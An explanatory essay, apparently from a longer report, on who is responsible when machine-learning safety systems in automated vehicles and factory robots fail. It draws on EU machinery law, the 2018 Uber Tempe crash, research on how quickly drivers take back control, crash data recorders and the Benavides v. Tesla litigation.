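Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers assess their own machines. Part A of Annex I lists the exceptions, where a notified body must always take part in the assessment. They include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. They also include machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems.

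The wording clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the factory, but the robot's detector stopped learning before it left the supplier. A lawyer could argue that retraining between versions makes its behaviour partially self-evolving, or that a network that stays the same until someone replaces it does not evolve. The second reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning, but it would exempt many detectors now on sale from the automatic requirement.

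The supplier might still need a notified body, because Part B of the annex includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If no such standard or specification covers a neural network that detects people, the supplier must use a notified body.

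The manufacturer can choose between different kinds of assessment. In one of these, the type examination, the notified body studies the design file and a sample of the product. The manufacturer must then report any change that could affect the product's conformity and get approval for it. If the detector had gone through a type examination, the supplier could not have treated the new network as a routine update.

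Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves the company's procedures for design, production and testing, and returns to audit them. The company can generally release new versions itself as long as it follows those procedures. This is practical for software that changes every month, but most of the protection depends on how good the procedures are.

### When a good process produces an unsafe machine

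The robot's supplier could pass such an audit with a written training plan, qualified staff, 12,000 test pictures and a signature on every release. The new network would still miss kneeling people, because the procedure required a lower average error and nobody had thought to add a requirement about posture.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes this objection to the UN rules. It argues that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety for the car, and that the result depends on the judgement of the people involved, even with an outside reviewer. It prefers objective tests of how the car performs. But it quotes NHTSA's view that the data and methods for such tests do not yet exist, so for now its alternative would leave the decision largely to the manufacturer. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a paperwork exercise.

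Some recent drafting supports the Alliance's objection. In July 2026 the working group considered a proposal to change "effective communication channels" to "the existence of communication channels" in guidance on safety management systems. Another proposal replaced the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a question about training plans. The stated reason for the first proposal was streamlining, and guidance cannot change the regulation. But an auditor can confirm that a channel exists in five minutes, far less than the days of interviews needed to find out whether engineers dare to use it.

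Frequent updates make the problem worse. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval is inadequate for software that keeps changing. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a separate management system for AI, covering training data, testing and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve each updated model. If countries accept the proposal, even more will depend on the quality of the process.

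Defenders of the UN approach reply that monitoring in service will catch what the audit missed. The fleet of 1,000 taxis described earlier would encounter its rare labelling fault about every nine days. A company that examined every case of sudden braking would soon notice that its software kept changing the label it gave to people with boxes. The authority could then demand a correction or withdraw its approval.

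The reply is strong for large fleets but weak for small ones, because ten taxis would encounter the same fault only once in two and a half years. Monitoring therefore works best when thousands of people are already exposed to the fault.

A company can shorten the wait by counting near misses. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 tested warning measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the measure ranks a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms based on these measures would probably be false.

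Monitoring also needs a sensor that can detect the error. The taxi's software left a record when it changed its label from sign to pedestrian. But if the robot's detector registers an empty floor while the arm swings at full speed within ten centimetres of a kneeling worker, the event looks like normal work. Only a second device or the worker could report it. The Commission's coming rules on monitoring AI in machinery would be much more useful if they required a way to collect such reports.

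The reports about cars will mostly go to authorities, so the public will still depend on somebody else to read them. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the distance their cars drive themselves, because a count of crashes means little without that figure. The AAMVA (2026), an association of American vehicle administrators, wants third-party review of every safety case and a public summary that leaves out trade secrets. These proposals are compatible with delegated checking. An authority could keep the 5,000 simulated crossings confidential and still publish the finding that nobody had tested the car with people carrying boxes.

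## Whether the person held responsible could have changed the outcome

If nobody tests the taxi with people carrying boxes, it will go into service with its fault, and someone will be held responsible after a crash. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what that person or company could have done differently. Blaming a safety driver who had time to brake gives that driver a reason to be more careful in future, but if the driver had no time, the next pedestrian is in just as much danger.

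A crash in Tempe, Arizona, provides unusually good evidence on this point, because the car recorded what both its software and its driver did. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

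### The Tempe crash, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
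| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to unknown object and assumes it is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
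| 1.2 | Returns to bicycle, now in the car's path; can no longer steer around it, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people doing that.

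Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the speed of impact.

Vasquez could probably have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it.

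Uber could also have changed the outcome at several points. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. After the crash, engineers solved both problems and left Volvo's system on.

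The software could also have braked better by itself. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres a second. If it had taken 0.2 seconds to build up brake pressure and then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, the most Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 39 km/h instead of 63. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive at the lower speed. The engineers would also have had to allow more abrupt braking, which they did after the crash.

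Managers had made it harder for a safety driver to do her job. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining driver had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber's self-driving division had no manager whose sole job was safety, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the cameras facing the drivers. In the ten months or so before the crash, they had caught 18 drivers using their phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the others.

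### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with drivers' complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and found that Herzberg's decision to cross there had contributed.

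Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no trial decided its civil liability either.

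The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly. That is a good objection to a system that sounds its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but a weaker defence of Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The prosecution punished someone who could have acted. But it left out the people who switched off the emergency brakes and removed the second driver, and their decisions affected every car in the fleet.

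### Mapping who held each safety task

One way to avoid overlooking such people is to write down beforehand who has to do what. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) propose a method that safety engineers can use during development or after an accident. The engineers first list every party involved, including companies and AI systems, with its tasks and the things it produces or relies on, such as a warning or a training record. They then draw a diagram that links each party to its tasks and shows who uses whose output and who is subordinate to whom.

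Next, they go through the diagram asking how each task could go wrong. They use a fixed set of prompts, adapted partly from the hazard studies that engineers carry out on chemical plants:

- **Insufficient:** someone did the task, but only in part.
- **Misassigned:** the wrong party has the task.
- **Overloaded:** one party has too much to do.
- **Duplicated or conflicting:** two parties do the same task and may get in each other's way.
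- **Missing:** nobody did it.
- **Early, late or out of order:** it happened at the wrong time.
- **Incorrect:** it went wrong in some other way.

In Ryan and colleagues' model of the Tempe crash, the driving system has to warn of a collision, and Vasquez has to watch for hazards and intervene. Uber has to analyse the risks of testing, train its drivers, check that they are paying attention and maintain a culture in which staff can raise concerns. The model marks the risk analysis, the safety culture and Vasquez's monitoring as insufficient, and the system's warning as late. In the diagram, poor risk analysis led to a poorly designed system, which warned too late and left Vasquez with more of the risk.

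They also list the legal duties behind each failure. Vasquez had a legal duty to pay attention. They found no law requiring Uber to check that she did, and knew of none requiring it to analyse the risks of its experimental system. This helps explain why Vasquez was prosecuted and Uber was not.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues' *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later version of the work, changes how the model treats Uber. The 2024 version expressed doubt about holding the company morally responsible for its risk analysis because staff had worked under great pressure to deliver. The later version's only test is whether others can fairly expect the company to justify what it did. Uber clearly meets that test, and the pressure to deliver becomes part of its explanation. However, the model still treats Uber as a single party, because the public reports do not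 name the people who made each decision.

The diagrams show who had a task but not how much that party could have changed the outcome. The method therefore needs another column for this when applied to the robot case.

| Party | Safety task | What went wrong | Could it have prevented Tuesday's injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's supplier | Test the new network on the postures people use at work | Insufficient | Yes, by adding pictures of kneeling people or withholding the release |
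| Robot's manufacturer | Analyse the effects of the update before sending it out | Missing | Yes, by delaying it |
| Integrator | Decide what the arm does when the detector is unsure | Incorrect | Yes, by slowing the arm at a score of 0.31, or by fitting a fence |
| Factory | Ask workers about the change | Missing | Probably, since they knew that people kneel there |
| Contractor | Test the zone after installation | Insufficient | Yes in principle, but nobody had mentioned kneeling |
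| Line operator | Stop the arm if it fails to slow | Misassigned | No, with under a second to react |

The people who could have prevented the injury could only have done so before Tuesday. "Misassigned" is the most useful entry in the table because it means the factory should give the line operator's task to a device.

### How long people take to resume control

Whether a driver's task is misassigned depends largely on how much time she needs to take over. Researchers usually measure this from the moment the car asks her to take over until she deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. One of these combined 520 results from earlier research and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases that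 four manufacturers reported, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds.

An average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 9, the average is only 2.7 seconds. A car that gives everyone 7 seconds' warning, a common choice in experiments, would still leave the tenth driver without enough time. Liang and colleagues found that a minority of drivers are typically much slower than the rest. They recommend that cars predict how long each driver will need and then add a margin. But if the warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

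A driver who has just taken over from an automated system may not yet be fully in control. In two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over before their speed and steering settled. A driver who takes over three seconds after a request may therefore drive unsteadily until 11 to 13 seconds after the request. A British court would treat her as the driver from the moment she takes control, but it should take those unsteady seconds into account.

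Some cars give far less warning. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lane issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving it. Even a driver who responded in 0.69 seconds, the fastest average in the 520 results, would have been too late. It would make no sense to blame a driver who relied on that request, although a driver watching the lane might have noticed the drift earlier.

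Drivers on real roads often act without a request from the system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed but require constant supervision. They examined 6,206 cases in which the driver was simply keeping to the lane or following another car. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where the driver braked or steered, she started before the system disengaged.

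This supports the case for operator responsibility, but the same recordings show how little time drivers can have. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average 1.2 seconds after they took over. This does not prove that taking over made things worse, since brakes need time to work and the system might have done no better. The recordings also leave out drivers who should have taken over but never did. The driver at Tempe came close to this, taking over only in the last fiftieth of a second before the crash.

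### How attention fades

A driver who is already watching the road can respond quickly, but people find it hard to keep watching a machine that seldom fails. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a radar-like display for rare signals, and within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of them. Researchers have replicated this finding many times since, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*.

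The evidence from driving is more mixed. In *Mind the road*, a simulator study from 2025, people who supervised a partly automated car became slightly slower at detecting hazards over time, while people who drove the car themselves did not. The two groups together showed no clear decline. Earlier simulator experiments found larger effects. Simulators may also understate the problem, because participants expect something to happen, whereas a commuter may go months without needing to intervene.

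Better automation can leave a driver less ready to intervene. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 kilometres and its owner drives 15,000 kilometres a year. She has to intervene 15 times a year, so she has good reason to stay alert. If an update reduces this to once every 30,000 kilometres, she will have to intervene only once every two years. The car can drive much further safely without her, but she is probably less prepared to take over when it needs help.

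This also limits what punishment can achieve. A driver who fears prosecution may leave her phone in her bag, which would have helped at Tempe. But attention also declines against people's will, according to the 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, and a threat cannot easily prevent that. An employer can do more. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

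### The moral crumple zone

Htin applies the phrase "moral crumple zone", coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, to Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human, who had only limited control, similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. This was a serious mistake, but the panel had misled them, and their training had not prepared them for the situation.

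Ryan and colleagues use a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs blame or legal liability for an AI system's outputs. They argue that others' failures at Tempe made Vasquez more likely to become one.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the nearest human. But she had more control than the idea suggests, since simply watching the road would have given her a good chance of stopping in time. Uber's reputation also suffered, because the NTSB published a detailed account of its failures. The line operator in the robot case would fit much better if a manager blamed her for failing to press a button within half a second.

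In a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Both also made mistakes in the Tempe crash, where the machine was the main driver.

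In a 2021 study by Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado, however, participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar crashes, even in situations that were hard for any driver. Together, the two studies suggest that people readily blame a machine for its mistakes when it drives alone, but blame it less when a human has also made a mistake. A company could therefore benefit from keeping a person at the wheel even if that person rarely prevents a crash. But the participants judged short, invented stories, whereas jurors may hear days of evidence about how the company designed its system.

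### Remote assistants

Driverless taxis have no safety driver, so the nearest human may be an assistant in a distant office. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that its assistants give the cars guidance but do not drive them remotely. That month the company told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

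That is about 43 cars for each assistant. Even if they did nothing but watch and divided their time equally, each car would get 1.4 seconds of attention a minute. An assistant who happened to be watching the car involved would have had only 0.9 seconds to notice the wrong label, less the time the video took to reach her, and she could not have braked the car. Naming her as responsible for the injury would make her a moral crumple zone.

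A remote assistant could fairly be required to explain a wrong answer if she had time to consider the question. In January 2024, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran a red light after an assistant gave it an incorrect instruction, and a moped rider who had started to enter the junction braked and fell. It could be fair to hold an assistant responsible for such an instruction if she had a clear picture and ten seconds to study it. If the video left out the traffic light, or a supervisor expected an answer in two seconds, the company should have to explain the instruction instead.

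The number of assistants is a poor measure of how well they do this work. A regulator would learn more from how often they give wrong answers, how long they take, and whether the car rejects dangerous instructions. German law already requires that last safeguard for manoeuvres that a technical supervisor approves. It would have helped here, since a car that can recognise a red light should be able to reject an instruction to drive through it.

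### What would vindicate operator responsibility

Supporters of operator responsibility need evidence that ordinary operators usually notice failures in time to prevent a crash, even after hours of nothing going wrong. Showing that an attentive person could have prevented a particular crash is not enough. They also need evidence that operators perform better when they know they will be held responsible for the result.

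An experiment could test both claims. Suppose 400 people each agree to supervise a reliable automated car on a test track for two hours, without knowing what the researchers are studying. The researchers tell half the drivers that they will lose their fee if the car hits anything, and tell the other half that the company is responsible for any collision. At the end of the two hours, the car fails to react to a dummy that an attentive driver could see for four seconds.

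| Result | Answerable drivers who stop in time | Other drivers who stop in time | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 of 200 | 150 of 200 | Responsibility prevents many collisions |
| B | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | Most drivers can help, but the threat adds nothing |
| C | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | The task is misassigned |

Result A would strongly support holding drivers responsible, at least for failures they can see coming. But 10 of the 200 answerable drivers would still hit the dummy, and a regulator would have to ask whether automatic braking could do better, as Volvo's simulation suggests it might have done at Tempe.

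Process plants could run a similar test more cheaply on the simulators they use for training. An instructor could make a pressure reading drift slowly from its true value and count how many operators notice within 20 minutes. Operators have a much better chance of passing than drivers because they have time to compare the reading with other instruments. If most operators missed the drift, the plant would need a better display or an automatic shutdown before it could fairly hold an operator responsible.

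## Whether records can show what the system did, and who may see them

Unlike an instructor at a plant simulator, who knows exactly when a pressure reading began to drift and when the operator noticed, somebody investigating a real accident has to work this out from whatever data the machines stored. The Tempe investigators knew that the software had labelled Herzberg a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact only because the test car recorded its classifications. An ordinary car or factory robot may store much less, and the company that made it usually holds the data. Operators, insurers and injured people therefore often depend on that company for their evidence.

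### What a record needs to contain

Suppose the man with the box stepped off the kerb 16 metres ahead of the driverless taxi. A good record of the crash might look like this:

| Kind of data | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Software and updates | Driving software 7.3; classifier 212, installed 11 days earlier | Which network made the error |
| Safety settings | Slow down for an unclear object only if its pedestrian score is at least 0.40 | Why the doubtful score did not slow the car |
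| Human interventions | Assistant approved a path around the van 14 seconds before impact; no later command | Nobody was steering or braking |
| Sensors | Lidar and cameras detected an object 1.5 seconds before impact | The sensors worked |
| Perception | For 0.9 seconds: sign 0.58, pedestrian 0.33. Then pedestrian 0.71 | Where the time went |
| Forecast and action | Object will stay still, hold 40 km/h. After 0.9 seconds: object will cross, brake fully | The brakes followed the label |

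An investigator can calculate from these entries that the car travelled 10 metres before it applied the brakes. It then needed 11 metres to stop, including the distance covered in the 0.2 seconds the brake pressure took to build up, but had 6 metres left, so it hit the man at about 30 km/h. If the software had labelled him correctly at once, the car would have stopped with 5 metres to spare.

The safety setting matters most for accountability, because a person chose it. At a threshold of 0.30, the car would have started to slow immediately. The record does not show who chose 0.40 or what they knew about people carrying boxes, so the investigator needs the company's test results and release decisions. The record also cannot show whether a careful human driver would already have slowed down, or why the network misclassified a man as a sign.

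To investigate the network itself, engineers need the original sensor data and the exact version of the software, so that they can rerun the software on the same data. Storing all the data is difficult because if the taxi's sensors produce a gigabyte a second, they produce 36 terabytes in a ten-hour shift. A company may therefore continually overwrite old data and save a detailed record only of events that trigger the recorder, such as a collision or hard braking.

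In the robot case, a recorder that started only when the detector reported a person would have missed the kneeling worker. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), a safety system for small language models, avoids this problem by also recording decisions to let something through. Each entry in its log, called a decision trace, gives the task, the rule applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. The equivalent entry for the robot would be "score 0.31, below 0.5, keep full speed". Ten such entries a second, at 20 bytes each, would fill about 6 gigabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store.

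Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when one stage of a system does not pass its evidence to the next. The final check, which decides whether to release an answer, was right 96 per cent of the time with the earlier evidence and 69.5 per cent without it. Their system handles text, so the figures do not carry over to machinery. But the robot's safety controller also lacks earlier evidence. It receives only "person" or "no person", so it cannot distinguish a doubtful score of 0.31 from a score of 0.02 for an empty floor.

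### Recorders and logging duties

No recorder that the law now requires in ordinary cars or machines would hold everything in the taxi's record. The main types differ in purpose and in how long they keep data:

| Record | Contents | Minimum storage | What it could show in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking, steering and airbags around a crash | Locked if an airbag inflates; otherwise a later event may overwrite it | The taxi's speed and braking |
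| Data storage system for automated driving | When the system switched on or off, or asked the driver to take over | 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use | The software was driving |
| Ethical black box (a proposal) | Continuous sensor data and the robot's internal states | Depends on the design | The score of 0.31 and the arm's response |
| AI Act logs | Events that help people to identify risks and monitor the system | Six months | Nothing directly, since neither machine is covered |
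| Machinery Regulation, software log | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | The new network arrived on Sunday |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems | One year after collection | The score of 0.31, if the rule covers the detector |

All new cars in the European Union have needed an event data recorder since July 2024. It stores data from the five seconds before a crash, but the taxi's collision might not trigger it. Under the United Nations rules, the usual trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Hitting an 80-kilogram man at 30 km/h slows a two-tonne car by about 1 km/h, and hard braking slows it by about another 4 km/h in that time. The recorder would therefore save the event only if something else triggered it, such as a bonnet that pops up to protect pedestrians.

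The data storage system for automated driving records who was driving. A United Nations regulation requires it in cars with automated lane keeping, where a driver has to take over on request. In Britain, the record could determine whether a user-in-charge still had immunity when the car crashed. But the regulation allows the recorded time to be wrong by up to a second, which could matter if the user took over close to the ten-second limit.

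In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an ethical black box for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would run continuously, without needing a trigger, and record the robot's internal decisions as well as its movements. No general law requires one. Independent investigators collect aircraft recorders after every serious accident, but if a factory installed an ethical black box, somebody outside the company would still need the right to examine its records.

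Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. For other systems, the supplier works out which events help to identify risks. A supplier could argue that it needs to log only detections and faults, although a person the system fails to detect is the greater danger.

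Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers have a similar duty under Article 26. The robot's logs would probably be on the factory's own computers. The Commission's new machinery rules need not reflect Article 26, so they could leave nobody with a duty to keep those logs.

The Machinery Regulation separately requires manufacturers to design control systems so that a log of interventions and safety software versions remains available for five years after each upload. For machines with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, the system must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. If "self-evolving" excludes a network that stopped learning before sale, the worker's robot needs only the first log, and an inspector could learn from it which network was running on Tuesday but not how that network scored the worker.

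Only a competent national authority can request data under these provisions, and it must give reasons. The injured worker therefore cannot use the regulation to get the data, but she could ask a court to order disclosure under the Product Liability Directive or request her personal data under the GDPR. The regulation states that the data are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements. A manufacturer might argue that this rules out any other use, but it would be surprising if that one word limited her rights under two other laws. The one-year retention limit is a more practical danger to her claim, because she normally has three years to sue under the directive and the data may be deleted before she does.

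### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs spent 17 months trying to get a record that Tesla had received within moments of the crash. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit an SUV parked beside the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. She died, and he was badly injured.

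The car packed its data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and sent it to the company. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's computers confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the unit holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it.

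According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched its index for the identification numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

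In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching the unit on to see what it held. He objected because starting it could launch a software update that might overwrite the data. The two sides agreed to let him work on a copy. He found the snapshot within minutes that October, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had arrived.

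The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She refused both requests in April 2025. A Tesla engineer had testified that someone at the company probably deleted the copy on its servers, but she was not persuaded that anyone had deliberately hidden or destroyed evidence. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before the trial, in time for their experts to use them. She called Tesla's failure negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

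That remedy may be too weak to make companies search carefully. If a record would raise the chance of losing a $40 million claim from 20 to 40 per cent, finding it would cost the company $8 million on average, while a costs order for overlooking it might come to $500,000. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter about safety information owed to the government. A company that fails to provide it must prove due diligence to escape conviction, which a negligent company could hardly do. The act creates no such offence for failing to answer an injured person.

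### The verdict and the appeal

From the snapshot, greentheonly made a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian at about 35 metres. At 100 km/h, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If the car had braked hard from 52 metres, it would still have hit the SUV, but at roughly 40 km/h.

Both sides used the video. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful", because they indicated that McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching. The two arguments are compatible. Tesla also told the court that the car had given McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. One of these was a warning that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

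In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Reuters (2025) reported that the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant, so the judgment does not require him to pay the rest. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

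The missing data probably affected the case beyond the evidence about the car. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to discuss its handling of the data. By Tesla's account, the judge ruled that this evidence could not justify punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Tesla reasonably argued that losing a file in 2019 does not make a car's design defective, but Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence supported it.

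Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 9 July in support of Tesla, disputes the plaintiffs' claim that the car should have had three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for objects outside the lane. The Chamber argues that none of these was standard in 2019, and that the last would have made cars brake for imaginary hazards. This dispute is about what Tesla should have built, so even a perfect record of the crash could not resolve it.

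The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

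### Secrecy against the need for proof

The Florida plaintiffs were lucky that the police had kept the car's computers for five years. Greentheonly, who recovered the data from them, believes he could not do the same with a new Tesla because the company has tightened access to crash data. Without a second copy of the data, injured people depend on the company's search, even when a court orders disclosure.

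Companies have real reasons for secrecy. A competitor could learn a lot about the taxi's software from a few hundred logs, including how the car weighs doubtful scores and when it brakes. The footage also shows other people, who may not want a stranger's lawyer to have it. In a factory, a manager could use the detector's log, which is meant to protect workers, to monitor how long each of them spent beside the conveyor.

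Laws differ on who may see crash data. The European Union gives event recorder data to national authorities for accident research, in a form that does not identify the vehicle. A 2015 US law makes the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent or a court order to see it. This protects a private driver, but a driverless taxi usually belongs to a company, so the law does not help a pedestrian hit by one.

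Britain's scheme will collect far more data and also restrict who can pass them on. The government can require an authorised self-driving entity to share information with public authorities and with private businesses such as insurers. The act's list of recipients does not mention injured people, but it is not exhaustive. Section 42 makes it an offence for anyone who obtains information under these requirements, or in response to an official notice, to disclose it without authority or use it for another purpose. Both rules also apply to anyone who receives the information later.

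Suppose the taxi company sends its log to the transport department, and an official emails a copy to the injured man. The official commits an offence unless regulations or another law allow the disclosure. If the man passes the log to a newspaper, he and the newspaper may also be committing an offence. The maximum penalty is a fine, so the act punishes leaking information less severely than withholding it from the government.

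A person has a defence under section 42 if they prove that the source of the information consented, that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful, or that the recipient had already lawfully received the information. Under the same section, permission to disclose normally does not extend to information that could harm commercial interests, unless the rules provide otherwise or the person disclosing it reasonably considers disclosure necessary for the purpose of the permission.

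The section is not yet in force, and the government has yet to write the regulations that will determine how secret the data are. Those regulations could let insurers and companies give every injured person a fixed extract, perhaps the six rows of the taxi's record, without the footage or the software. Otherwise the public is sure of only an annual report on the general performance of authorised vehicles. The government will also be able to require a company to convert its data into a usable form. The Florida plaintiffs would have welcomed this power, since they complained that Tesla had given them logs they could not search.

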